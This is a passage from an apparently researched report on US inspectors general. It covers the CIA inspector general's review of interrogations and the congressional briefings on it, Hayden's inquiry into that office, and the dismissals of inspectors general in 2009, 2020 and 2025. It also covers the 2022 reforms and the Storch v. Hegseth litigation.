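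The Senate committee found in 2014 that the review contained inaccurate information from CIA staff that was never corrected, according to Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*. For example, the review credits Mohammed's interrogation with helping lead to the arrest of Saleh al-Marri, but the FBI had arrested al-Marri in December 2001, more than a year before the CIA captured Mohammed. (Six Republicans, including Chambliss and Burr, dissented from the committee's study in *Minority Views*.) Helgerson also repeated the general counsel's statement that no member of Congress at the early 2003 briefings had expressed concern. But Representative Jane Harman had written to the general counsel about her concerns right after her briefing, according to Point of Order's *The CIA OIG Report on Enhanced Interrogations and Congressional Briefings* (2009). The committees' leaders were therefore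 reading some of the CIA's mistaken claims in a document that carried an independent official's authority.

### Who in Congress saw the review

The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, Pat Roberts and Jay Rockefeller, had a copy in June 2004, according to the national security blog emptywheel (2009). On July 13 Helgerson presented his findings to Harman and Porter Goss, the leaders of the House committee.

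Goss and Harman heard Helgerson's criticism of the interrogation program and management's defense of it in the same meeting. The CIA's *Memorandum for the Record* (2004) shows that the agency's head of congressional affairs had asked for the meeting, and that the head of operations and the general counsel also spoke. Helgerson told the members that much had gone right and that the interrogations were legal. But he thought officers had used the waterboard excessively on one detainee, and it bothered him that the Justice Department's opinion did not address the interrogations as the CIA had actually carried them out. Harman asked why the director's rules had come so late. The general counsel then explained that the CIA was seeking new approval to keep using the techniques. The memorandum is the agency's version of the meeting, and Helgerson may have been blunter than it suggests.

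Roberts and Rockefeller got their own briefing on the techniques two days later, according to a list of briefings compiled by the CIA (2009). Rockefeller recalled in *Additional Views* that the CIA refused his 2005 request for more than 100 documents cited in the IG's report. He also tried to start a full investigation, but others blocked it, and at times he could not consult his own staff. The rest of the committee first heard about the program on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush disclosed it to the public. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

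### What changed, and what did not

The CIA's director suspended the enhanced techniques in June 2004. It is hard to say how much credit Helgerson deserves, because that spring the press had published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and somebody had leaked one of the Justice Department's legal memoranda. The general counsel blamed those two events for the attorney general's new reluctance to defend the program. The CIA was using some of the techniques again by August.

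Helgerson got the legal opinion he had asked for, but it helped the program continue. In May 2005 the Justice Department concluded that the techniques did not violate the treaty commitment either, relying partly on the CIA's claims about their effectiveness. The Senate committee later found those claims inaccurate.

The clearest remedy was a criminal case. The CIA Office of Inspector General and the Justice Department had jointly investigated the death in Afghanistan, and prosecutors charged the contractor, David Passaro, with assault in June 2004. A jury convicted him in 2006. The department declined to prosecute anyone for threatening al-Nashiri with the gun and the drill.

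Congress moved much more slowly. In February 2008 it voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama imposed the same restriction in January 2009. That March the Senate committee voted 14 to 1 to begin its own study of the program. Feinstein, who chaired the committee from 2009, traced the study to the destroyed videotapes rather than to Helgerson's review. The committee's members had learned of the destruction from newspapers, and the CIA then offered to let them see the written records of the interrogations.

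### Hayden investigates the inspector general

Porter Goss left Congress to become the CIA's director in September 2004, two months after Helgerson briefed him. In 2005 he asked Helgerson in writing not to start new reviews of the interrogation program until Helgerson had finished the current ones.

At Congress's request, Helgerson had also examined the CIA's failures before the September 11 attacks. He concluded in 2005 that former director George Tenet and other senior officials had not performed satisfactorily, and recommended that special panels consider whether to reprimand them. Tenet replied that the IG was "flat wrong", and Goss refused to convene the panels. Michael Hayden, who succeeded Goss, published a summary in August 2007. In *CIA Director's Statement on the Release of the 9/11 IG Report*, Hayden (2007) told employees that he did so only because a new law required it within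 30 days.

By then Hayden had been looking into Helgerson's office for several months. He had given the job to Robert Deitz, a lawyer who had worked for him at the NSA. The inquiry became public in October 2007. Hayden said on television that reports about Helgerson's investigations had "raised questions" in his mind, according to a news article in the CIA's *Initial Request* file, but he did not say which investigations he meant. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that most of the pressure came from senior operations officers who felt that Helgerson had criticized them unfairly. They complained that his reports gave their explanations too little weight and that some cases dragged on for years. A CIA spokesman told CBS News that everyone involved believed in an independent and rigorous IG.

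Frederick Hitz, the first IG under the 1989 law, called the inquiry "a terrible idea", according to Democracy Now!'s *CIA Orders Investigation of Top Watchdog* (2007). Critics expected officers to stop cooperating with Helgerson for fear of retribution. Silvestre Reyes, the Democrat who chaired the House intelligence committee, found the inquiry "troubling", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers criticize CIA inquiry*. Kit Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, was also concerned, according to Kim (2007) in *CIA Investigates Its Own Watchdog, the Inspector General*.

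Deitz's inquiry ended in early 2008 with changes that Hayden described as voluntary. Helgerson's office would get a quality control officer, who had to attest that each report included the evidence in favor of the people it criticized. The office would also get an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns, record more of its interviews, and let the people under investigation read drafts. A senior Democratic aide on the Senate committee thought most of the changes looked "innocuous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA places controls on its inspector general*.

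The aide was probably right about the measures, several of which any careful investigator might adopt. How Hayden obtained them is more worrying. He could not dismiss Helgerson, but he had a close adviser spend months examining the IG's work while the IG was still investigating the agency's most sensitive program.

### A search of the Senate's own files

In 2014 the CIA's IG had to decide whether the agency had wronged Congress itself. The Senate committee's staff had been studying the interrogations in a building the CIA leased, on computers it supplied, with a section of the network set aside for them. Among the files they found an internal CIA review of the same records, which the agency had not intended to share. In January CIA employees searched the Senate staff's section to find out how the staff had got the review. Feinstein disclosed the search in a Senate speech that March, and CIA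 director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked the committee's computers.

In July David Buckley, then the IG, concluded that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to. He reported that the three specialists had lacked candor in interviews. He also found that the CIA had relied on inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the Senate staff. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation.

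Brennan then appointed an accountability board, chaired by former Democratic senator Evan Bayh, to decide whether anyone deserved punishment. The other members were a former White House counsel and three CIA officers. In January 2015 the board disagreed with Buckley and recommended no discipline. It thought the employees had acted reasonably, because they were dealing with a possible security breach and the CIA and the committee had never signed a clear agreement about who could look at what.

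The missing agreement is a fair reason for leniency. But the CIA's director chose the board, and most of its members worked for him. Buckley could establish what had happened and tell the committee, but the agency he had criticized decided the consequences. He left the CIA the same month, and the agency said he was going to the private sector.

### What researchers have concluded

Shirin Sinnar, a law professor at Stanford, compared several IG reviews of national security practices, including Helgerson's, in *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013). She found that the best of them made secret practices more transparent, identified violations of law that no court had examined, and in some cases challenged conduct where the law was unclear. The reviews were much weaker at getting redress for victims, holding senior officials responsible or changing an agency's rules. Sinnar read a few prominent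 reviews closely, which suits questions about their quality, but she could not tell how typical they were, because the reviews that stay classified may be better or worse.

Ryan Check and Afsheen John Radsan based their skeptical account of the CIA's statutory IG mainly on the office's public history. Radsan's work in the CIA general counsel's office from 2002 to 2004 gave him useful knowledge of the agency, but that office had also arranged legal approval for the interrogations. They found that the IG had exposed no major failing that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which is a demanding standard. Helgerson did not discover the interrogation program, and the press revealed much of it, but his staff documented what was on the interrogation tapes before the CIA destroyed them.

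Researchers would find it especially hard to study statistically whether reports by secret agencies' IGs lead to hearings or reforms, because the CIA's IG publishes few reports and the intelligence committees usually meet in private. Even a complete count of reports and hearings would not show whether a report had caused a reform, as the events of spring 2004 illustrate.

### Small waste and timid officers

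Paul Light argued in *Monitoring Government* (1993) that IGs spent too much effort catching individual rule-breakers and too little examining whether programs were designed to work. Recovered dollars and convictions are easy to count, and both Congress and the president can take credit for them. Light drew largely on interviews and surveys about ordinary departments, when the CIA's statutory IG was only a few years old.

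The large national security reviews partly answer his criticism, but Congress had to ask for several of them. It ordered the IGs' joint report on warrantless surveillance and required the Justice Department's IG to examine national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand telephone and financial records without a judge's approval. In March 2007 that IG reported that 22 percent of the 77 case files his staff sampled contained possible violations that the FBI had not reported. Congress held hearings within weeks, and the FBI set up a new compliance office. The IG had published most of his findings and, as with the Ukraine complaint, the president's opponents controlled a committee that wanted to use them, neither of which was true of Helgerson's review in 2004.

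Critics also say that IGs make intelligence officers too timid to take useful risks. The evidence for this comes mostly from people IGs have investigated, and nobody outside the CIA can see which operations its officers decided not to attempt. Hayden's officers had reason to complain about slow investigations, since a case that lasts for years can stall the career of someone who did nothing wrong. But CIA officers told Helgerson's team, without being asked, that the program itself frightened them. They worried that they might one day face legal action and that the government would not stand behind them. One predicted that in ten years "we're going to be sorry we're doing this", though he thought it necessary. Clear rules would have protected such officers better than a less inquisitive IG, and Helgerson had faulted the agency for issuing those rules late.

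## How were inspectors general removed in 2020?

Between April 3 and May 15, 2020, President Trump dismissed two Senate-confirmed IGs and replaced two acting ones. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice of each dismissal, with his reasons. He sent brief letters and immediately put both IGs on paid leave, so they had stopped working before Congress could respond. President Obama had removed an IG in much the same way in 2009, and a federal appeals court had declined to reinstate the IG.

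### Reagan's dismissals and the notice rule

The 1978 Act let the president remove an IG at any time, provided he told both chambers of Congress why. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 IGs then serving, confirmed and acting, on the day he took office in January 1981. The senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the House Government Operations Committee warned that this could politicize the office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024). Reagan then renominated five of the 15, and the controversy died down. L. H. Fountain, the committee's chairman, still thought the dismissals had made IGs look like "political appointees, who expect to be removed" with each new administration.

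Senators from both parties asked the next two presidents-elect to keep the IGs they inherited. IGs stayed in their posts through every later change of president until 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

In 2008 Congress required the president to send it his reasons for removing an IG at least 30 days beforehand, instead of at the time of the removal. The Senate committee behind the change wanted time for "an appropriate dialogue" if a removal looked political. The House had passed a stronger version, which would have given IGs seven-year terms and let the president dismiss them only for listed reasons. But IGs disagreed about that idea, as Garvey recounts, and Congress dropped it. Some feared that an IG who was very hard to remove would become isolated from the agency.

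The 2008 law did not limit the president's reasons for removing an inspector general or specify how detailed his explanation had to be. It also did not require him to let the inspector general keep working during the 30-day notice period.

### Obama and Gerald Walpin

Gerald Walpin was the IG of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the AmeriCorps volunteer program. He investigated allegations that Kevin Johnson, a former basketball star who called himself a friend of Obama's, had misused AmeriCorps grants at a charter school, for example by having volunteers wash his car. In September 2008 the corporation suspended Johnson from receiving federal grants, and that November Sacramento elected him mayor. In 2009 the corporation and federal prosecutors settled the case and lifted the suspension, over Walpin's objections.

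Walpin criticized the settlement and the corporation's managers at a board meeting on May 20, 2009. Some board members thought he became confused while answering questions, though his deputy said he had only lost his place in his notes. The board's chairman went to the White House that afternoon to complain.

On June 10 Norman Eisen, Obama's ethics counsel, called Walpin and gave him an hour to resign. Walpin refused, and the White House cut him off from his office, staff and email the same day. The next day, Obama wrote to Congress that he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in Walpin. When senators pressed for more reasons, Eisen cited the board meeting and accused Walpin of disrupting the agency's work.

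Republican congressional staff investigated and published the Senate Finance Committee and House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Firing of the Inspector General* (2009). They concluded that Eisen had relied on the board's chairman and on two managers whom Walpin had criticized, and had never asked Walpin for his side. The staff had a partisan interest in that conclusion, and the White House had withheld some documents from them. But Eisen's review does seem to have been thin. (Obama had co-sponsored the notice requirement when he was a senator.)

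Walpin sued to get his job back and lost in January 2011. Henderson (2011), writing for a three-judge panel in *Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Services*, held that paid leave was not removal. Walpin had stayed on the payroll until July 18, more than 30 days after Obama's letter, and the law gave him "no right to continued duty performance" in the meantime. She also found that Obama's one-sentence explanation met the law's "minimal" requirement.

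The ruling was fairly narrow. Walpin had asked for an order restoring him to office, which courts grant only when the right to it is "clear and indisputable", and he had given up the chance to seek a declaration that Obama broke the law. Still, the next president now had wording and a procedure that had survived a court challenge.

### Michael Atkinson

On the night of Friday, April 3, 2020, Trump notified the intelligence committees that he would remove Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community. Trump wrote that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him, and Atkinson went on leave immediately. Seven months earlier, Atkinson had told the House intelligence committee that the acting DNI was holding back the Ukraine complaint.

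The next day, Trump told reporters that Atkinson had done "a terrible job", had taken "a fake report" to Congress, and should have read the record of the call with Ukraine's president first, according to remarks published by The American Presidency Project. Asked whether he had consulted the Senate's Republican leader, Trump said he had "the absolute right" to make the decision. CNN (2020) reported that Atkinson said that Sunday it was "hard not to think" Trump had lost confidence in him for doing his legal duty.

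The motive in this case is hardly in dispute, because the White House eventually sent Congress a transcript of those remarks as the president's official reason. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican and longtime supporter of IGs, had demanded an explanation. In *Statement of Senator Charles E. Grassley* (2020), he inferred that Trump had removed Atkinson for trying to get the complaint to Congress so quickly, for his part in the impeachment, or both. Trump had said there was "no rush", but Grassley pointed to the law's 14-day deadline. Grassley also said he understood why the president was irritated.

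Thomas Monheim became acting IC IG. He had been general counsel of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and, before that, a lawyer in the DNI's office. Grassley objected to some of Trump's other temporary choices that spring, but Monheim appears to have been a sound one, since President Biden nominated him for the permanent post in 2021 and the Senate confirmed him.

### Glenn Fine and Christi Grimm

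Four days after the letter about Atkinson, Trump replaced Glenn Fine, the acting IG of the Defense Department. Other IGs had just picked Fine to lead a committee that would oversee about $2 trillion in coronavirus relief. Only a serving IG could hold that position, so Fine lost it along with his acting title. The New York City Bar Association criticized this consequence in *Protecting the Independence of the Federal Inspector General Offices* (2020). Fine went back to being the office's principal deputy.

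Sean O'Donnell, the IG of the Environmental Protection Agency, took over at the Pentagon while keeping his old job. He was at least an IG already, and he did not work for the secretary of defense. But he now had to run two offices, including the one that audits the largest department in the government.

Trump did not have to give Congress notice or reasons for replacing Fine, because the 2008 rule covered only the removal or transfer of an IG, and Fine was a deputy filling a vacant IG post. The Vacancies Act, which governs temporary appointments, appears to leave the choice of an acting official largely to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020). Without a written reason, it is much harder to say why Trump replaced Fine than why he dismissed Atkinson.

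Christi Grimm was running the IG's office at the Department of Health and Human Services as its principal deputy. In late March her staff surveyed administrators at 323 hospitals, who described severe shortages of coronavirus tests and medical supplies, according to Public Citizen. When reporters raised the findings at a White House briefing on April 6, Trump demanded the IG's name and accused her of political bias. He announced a nominee for the permanent post on May 1.

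Trump did not replace Grimm, though she often appears on lists of the IGs he removed that spring. The Senate never confirmed his nominee, and she went on running the office. The public attack on her, followed by the nomination, may still have made other acting IGs more cautious about what they published.

### Steve Linick

On May 15, Trump notified Congress that he was removing Steve Linick, who had been the State Department's IG since 2013. The only reason he gave was again that he had lost confidence in the IG. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo confirmed that he had recommended the dismissal.

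Linick's office had at least two open inquiries involving Pompeo, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Engel, Maloney, Menendez, Connolly and Castro Release Transcript of Interview*. One examined whether Pompeo and his wife had misused the department's staff and resources. The other examined Pompeo's 2019 emergency declaration, which let him approve more than $8 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates without the usual congressional review.

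Brian Bulatao, the department's under secretary for management and an old friend of Pompeo's, gave its fuller explanation in a letter that the White House (2020) forwarded to Grassley in June. Bulatao described a leak to the press. In September 2019 The Daily Beast had reported on a draft IG report critical of Brian Hook, Trump's envoy for Iran, citing two people "involved in carrying out the investigation". Bulatao wrote that Linick had agreed to refer the leak to the IGs' umbrella body. Linick instead asked Fine's office at the Pentagon to investigate, and then refused to give the department the resulting report.

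Fine's investigators had found no evidence that anyone in Linick's office was the source. But they discovered that Linick had sent password-protected drafts of the Hook report to his personal Gmail account eight times in six days, which his office's rules forbade.

Some of these complaints are reasonable. Linick should not have used Gmail, and it was awkward for him to choose who would investigate his own office and how far the investigation would go. But Bulatao acknowledged that the department first saw the Pentagon's report on June 2, after Trump had announced the dismissal, so the Gmail finding cannot have been an original reason for it. Grassley noted that the umbrella body doesn't usually investigate leaks and has little money to do so, and that IGs commonly ask one another to look into problems in their own offices.

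### Paid leave as a way around the notice period

Linick formally remained the IG for 30 days after Trump's letter, but the department ended his access to the building and told him not to contact his staff about official business without permission. When he later asked his former deputy for a copy of the leak report so he could prepare to testify to Congress, Bulatao cited the request as misconduct.

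The 30 days in the 2008 rule were meant to give Congress time to talk a president out of a bad decision. With the IG on leave, the president could wait out the period while a successor of his choice took control of the files and open cases. Congress could still protest, but it had already lost its informant. In their April 8 letter about Atkinson, Grassley and other senators from both parties objected that putting him on leave immediately had in effect removed him before the 30 days were up.

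### Acting inspectors general with another job in the department

An IG's deputy normally takes over when the post falls vacant. Trump instead chose Stephen Akard, who led the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions and kept that job while he was acting IG. Akard therefore still answered to Pompeo, whom he was supposed to investigate as acting IG. Bulatao promised that Akard would keep the two roles "wholly separate" and withdraw from particular cases where appropriate.

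Also on May 15, Trump replaced the acting IG at the Department of Transportation, Mitch Behm, with Howard Elliott, who remained the head of the department's pipeline safety agency. The confirmed IG had retired earlier that year, so this too was a replacement rather than a dismissal, and the notice rule did not apply. House Democrats said that Behm's office had been looking into whether Secretary Elaine Chao favored Kentucky, which her husband, Mitch McConnell, represented in the Senate. To explain the change, the White House cited only Elliott's qualifications, which included seven years as a police officer and a long career in railroad safety.

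Grassley (2020) warned Trump about these arrangements in a letter of May 18. An acting IG who still worked for the secretary could read every confidential file in the IG's office, including whistleblowers' names and complaints. An employee who had complained to the IG about the secretary might find that one of the secretary's subordinates now had the complaint. The damage could be greater in an intelligence agency, where the IG may be the only outsider an employee can lawfully approach.

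### The administration's case

Pat Cipollone, the White House counsel, defended the removals in a letter to Grassley on May 26. He argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for supervising every executive officer, including IGs, and that the president has a "right and duty" to remove one in whom he has lost confidence (White House 2020). The 1978 Act allowed the president to remove an IG. Reagan had removed all of them. Obama had used the same wording about lost confidence when he removed Walpin, and the appeals court had accepted both that explanation and the paid leave. Cipollone added that presidents of both parties had doubted whether Congress could demand notice. George H. W. Bush wrote in 1989, when he signed the law creating the CIA's statutory IG, that he would explain a removal out of courtesy rather than obligation.

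This is a good argument about the president's power, which Grassley did not dispute, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular removal was justified. A president can lose confidence in an IG who has embarrassed him as easily as in one who is careless. The Senate committee behind the 1978 Act expected presidents to have a better reason than embarrassment. Cipollone's letter did not explain either dismissal, and Grassley replied that it had "failed to address" the requirement for a good reason, according to CNN (2020).

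Susan Collins, another Republican senator, had already called Atkinson's dismissal unwarranted and Trump's rationale unpersuasive, according to *Senator Collins Joins Bipartisan Call to Safeguard Inspector General Independence* (Office of Senator Collins, 2020). Grassley went further and announced on June 4 that he would hold up two of Trump's nominees, including Christopher Miller, his choice to lead the National Counterterrorism Center. Grassley received Bulatao's letter and the transcript about Atkinson eight days later, and then let the nominations proceed.

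Grassley had used the same tactic against Obama over Walpin's removal. Both times it got the White House to give more reasons, but none of the three IGs got his job back. The official explanation for Atkinson's removal arrived ten weeks after Trump's first letter, long after the notice period had ended.

### What later inquiries found about Linick's removal

The House Foreign Affairs Committee, then under Democratic control, investigated Linick's dismissal with the House oversight committee and Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Linick testified on June 3 that Bulatao had "tried to bully" him, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Excerpts from Joint Transcribed Interview* (2020). He also said Bulatao and the department's acting legal adviser had told him not to investigate the arms sales. His dismissal came a week after the House committee asked for an update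 on his inquiry into the sales, according to The National Interest's *Mike Pompeo’s 'Friend' Tried to Stop Saudi Arms Investigation*.

Pompeo said he had "no sense of" what Linick was investigating, but acknowledged answering written questions from Linick's office, reportedly about the arms sales. He refused to testify to the committee. Three senior officials appeared in his place on September 16 and denied that the arms inquiry had anything to do with the dismissal, according to PBS's *State denies improper inspector general firing, defends Saudi arms sales* (2020). The White House had told the committee in June that Congress could not inquire into the removal of an IG any more than it could inquire into a pardon.

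The investigations continued without Linick. In August his former office reported that Pompeo had acted within his legal authority when he declared the emergency, according to Finnegan's *Pompeo says 'full' vindication, but watchdog report finds fault* (2020). The office also found that the department had not fully assessed or reduced the risk to civilians from the weapons, according to Roll Call's *Democrats accuse Pompeo allies of cover-up over IG firing* (2020). In April 2021, after Pompeo had left office, the IG's office reported that he and his wife had asked employees to do personal tasks for them more than 100 times, contrary to federal ethics rules.

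None of this proves why Pompeo wanted Linick removed. The leak had annoyed the department's leaders for months, and Pompeo may have sincerely distrusted Linick. But Pompeo had a personal interest in both inquiries, and the official who gave Congress the reasons for the dismissal was one of the two who had told Linick not to investigate the arms sales. Retaliation seems more likely than not, though the evidence is weaker than in Atkinson's case, where Trump stated his reasons.

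## Did the reforms of 2022 protect inspectors general in 2025?

The reforms did not stop President Trump from dismissing about 17 IGs by email on January 24, 2025. A law passed in December 2022 required him to give Congress detailed reasons 30 days before removing an IG, but he sent Congress no notice. A federal judge later called it "obvious" that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the IGs. The 2022 rules about who may serve as acting IG worked better. At the Pentagon, the dismissed IG's deputy took over and soon opened an inquiry into the secretary of defense.

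### What Congress changed in 2022

The Securing Inspector General Independence Act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense bill. Its main rules, and a companion provision on vacancies in the same bill, each answered something presidents had done, mostly in 2020:

| What presidents had done | What the law now requires |
|---|---|
| Told Congress only that they had lost confidence in the IG (Walpin, Atkinson, Linick) | A "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", 30 days before the removal |
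| Put the IG on leave at once, so that the notice period meant nothing | 15 days' notice of any leave, and no leave in the 30 days before a removal, unless the president finds that the IG's presence poses a threat |
| Replaced an acting IG without telling Congress why (Fine, Behm) | 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons |
| Chose an acting IG who still worked for the agency's head (Akard, Elliott) | The IG's "first assistant", normally the deputy, takes over, and the president may substitute only someone from an IG's office |
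| Left a post without a confirmed IG for years (the Pentagon, 2016 to 2022) | An explanation to Congress if the president has nominated nobody within 210 days, with a target date |

The president must also name anyone investigating the IG over a matter related to the removal and give Congress the findings of any completed inquiry. Under this rule, Trump would have had to tell Congress that the Pentagon's investigators had found no evidence that Linick's office leaked the report on Brian Hook.

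An acting IG drawn from another IG's office must have worked in an IG's office at a senior pay grade for at least 90 days of the previous year. That requirement would have ruled out Akard and Elliott, but also Thomas Monheim, the acting IC IG, who seems to have been a better choice. Trump could still have put Sean O'Donnell in charge of the Pentagon's office, with 30 days' notice, because a serving IG may temporarily fill one other IG's post.

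The succession rule applies when an IG "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, with no mention of dismissal. The Congressional Research Service and Goldsmith (2025), a law professor and former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, both read the rule as covering dismissed IGs, but a president's lawyers might disagree.

Four days after the 2022 act became law, Congress re-enacted the 1978 Act as part of the U.S. Code, using the text as of October 2021. The printed section on removal therefore still requires only "reasons", and the 2022 wording appears in the notes to the Code's *Appointments* section. The Congressional Research Service treats the new wording as the law in force.

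### The rules for intelligence agencies, and the proposals that failed

Congress wrote the same limits on removal, leave and succession into the U.S. Code sections on the IC IG and the CIA's IG. The president sends notices about these two IGs to the intelligence committees rather than to both full chambers, so the public may never see the reasons. The 1978 Act's version of the rules covers the IGs of the Defense Department, the NSA, the NRO and the Defense Intelligence Agency, though the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency must give the notice about its IG.

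The CIA's IG must have experience in foreign intelligence, but an acting replacement need not. A president could therefore lawfully choose a senior auditor from the Agriculture Department's IG office, for example, to run the CIA's IG office temporarily. The default successor is still the CIA IG's own deputy.

Congress left out for-cause protection, which would have let a president dismiss an IG only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. Garvey recounts that the House passed it in May 2020 in the HEROES Act, a coronavirus relief bill. The House passed it again in 2021, in a bill that would also have let IGs subpoena testimony from former officials. That power might have helped with witnesses like those who refused to discuss the NSA's surveillance program. The House and Senate dropped both provisions in negotiations. Goldsmith had supported the new vacancy rules but thought reform of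 the removal power "hopeless" because he expected the courts to reject it.

### Two early tests under Biden

President Biden used the new rules twice in the spring of 2024. On March 29 he told Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays pensions to railroad workers. According to the Congressional Research Service, his letter again said that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in the IG. But his lawyers added that a committee of the IGs' umbrella body had found "credible evidence" that Dickman had abused his staff and tried to impede its investigation.

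Biden also put Dickman on leave immediately, after finding that his presence threatened "legitimate government interests". That phrase could cover much more than bullying. Senator Grassley objected that the letter gave too little detail about the removal and the leave.

The second case went more smoothly. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House science committee had written to Biden asking him to replace the acting IG at the Commerce Department after allegations of retaliation against whistleblowers. On May 1 Biden cited their letter and gave 30 days' notice that an official from the Interior Department's IG office would take over.

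In both cases, investigators outside the White House had already raised concerns about the official. Biden had little to lose by explaining himself, so the episodes showed only that the rules could work when a president was willing to follow them.

### The emails of January 24, 2025

Four days into his second term, on a Friday night, Trump had his director of presidential personnel, Sergio Gor, send identical two-sentence emails to about 17 IGs. Gor wrote that "due to changing priorities" their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The agencies then cut off the IGs' access to their buildings, devices and networks.

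Trump dismissed the IGs of all but two of the cabinet departments, according to the Associated Press' *Federal judge refuses to reinstate 8 former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025). The exceptions were Justice and Homeland Security. At least three of the dismissed IGs oversaw classified work:

- **Robert Storch, Defense Department.** His office could examine special access programs and the defense intelligence agencies. He had previously been the NSA's first Senate-confirmed IG.
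- **Cardell Richardson, State Department.** The department has its own intelligence bureau, one of the 18 bodies under the DNI.
- **Teri Donaldson, Energy Department.** The department maintains the country's nuclear weapons and also has an intelligence office.

The 17 did not include the IGs of the CIA or the NSA. That could hardly have reassured an intelligence IG, because the CIA's IG relies on the same notice rule that Trump had just ignored in Storch's case.

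Hannibal Ware, the IG of the Small Business Administration and chair of the umbrella body, was among those dismissed. He replied to Gor that night, saying the emails were not "legally sufficient" to remove Senate-confirmed IGs. The next day, Trump defended the dismissals as "a very common thing to do". According to Goldsmith, Trump said he did not know the IGs, but that some people thought some of them "were unfair or were not doing the job".

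Reagan dismissed every IG in 1981, but Congress did not yet require advance notice. In 2020 Trump notified Congress by letter and waited the required 30 days, but in 2025 he did neither.

### Who took over

Three days after the emails, Goldsmith wrote that the "real bite" of the 2022 act lay in its limits on replacements. A senior career official would normally take over each office, and Trump could substitute only someone already working for an IG. What happened at the Pentagon supports his view. Storch's deputy, Steven Stebbins, became acting IG. In April 2025 he opened a review of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss planned air strikes in Yemen. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the review. That December, the office reported that Hegseth had broken the department's rules.

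René Rocque, the Education Department's deputy inspector general, became acting IG in January when Trump dismissed her boss. In a May 23 letter, she told House committees that the department had spent six weeks delaying or refusing her office's requests for documents and interviews, Pasternak writes. Trump removed her as acting IG 12 days later, on June 4. If her letter prompted her removal, he cannot have given Congress the required 30 days' notice.

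The limits on acting IGs also don't apply to permanent ones. The Senate confirmed some new IGs in 2025, though Goldsmith had expected that it probably would not. Cheryl Mason became the IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs that August, a month after leaving a job as senior adviser to its secretary. Christopher Fox, the former Gabbard aide, became IC IG in October. Pasternak reports that six of the first eight IGs Trump appointed after January 2025 had held political or policy jobs in his administrations. Nothing in the 2022 act prevents such appointments. The 1978 Act requires that IGs be chosen without regard to political affiliation, but it depends on senators to enforce that requirement.

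Most posts stayed empty for longer. In October 2025, more than 75 percent of presidentially appointed IG positions had no confirmed holder. Because the law provides no penalty, a president can ignore the rule on vacancies, leaving the post empty and Congress without an explanation.

### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the dismissed IGs, including Storch, Richardson and Ware, sued on February 12, 2025. They asked the court to declare the dismissals legally ineffective, let them return to work and award them back pay. Walpin had given up the chance to seek a declaration that Obama broke the law, so this lawsuit could settle a question his case had left open.

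Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief two days later and heard full arguments on March 27, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Storch v. Hegseth*. Florida and Tennessee filed briefs supporting the government, as did Eric Soskin, a former Transportation Department IG.

The Justice Department argued that the president could dismiss IGs "at any time and with no preconditions". It noted that the notice rule and the power of removal appear in separate sentences of the statute, with "no grammatical connection between them". On that reading, an IG's removal would take effect even if the president gave no notice. The department also argued that the notice rule was unconstitutional.

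On September 24, 2025, Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the act, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. She declined to reinstate the IGs, though she wrote that they "deserved better from their government." A court will order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot compensate for later, and she held that losing 30 days of work did not qualify. Trump could also send Congress a proper notice the day after she reinstated the IGs and lawfully dismiss them a month later.

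Her reasoning follows ordinary rules about injunctions, but it leaves the 30-day notice period with very little force. Congress created the period mainly for its own benefit, while the plaintiffs were the IGs, who had to show harm to themselves. Under this ruling, a president who skips the notice risks only having to provide back pay later.

In March Reyes had also asked what reinstatement would achieve if the IGs then spent their 30-day notice period on leave. The 2022 act was supposed to prevent such leave, but it made an exception for threats. Biden had used that exception the first time he removed an IG, and nothing would have stopped Trump from trying to do the same.

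Reyes paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, which concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. She did not decide whether the notice rule was constitutional or whether the IGs were owed money. Meanwhile, Trump kept dismissing IGs. In October 2025 he removed Parisa Salehi, the IG of the Export-Import Bank, without giving proper notice or any reason, according to Pasternak. Pasternak counts 21 dismissals by early 2026, while Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, put the total at nearly 20 in June 2026.

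The case resumed after the Supreme Court ruled. The two sides filed a joint report on July 13, 2026, and a week later Reyes told them to prepare to seek summary judgment, a decision without a trial. She set deadlines in early August and a conference for the week of August 24. No later ruling was public by early December 2026, so no court has decided whether the dismissals were legally effective.

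### Is the notice rule constitutional?

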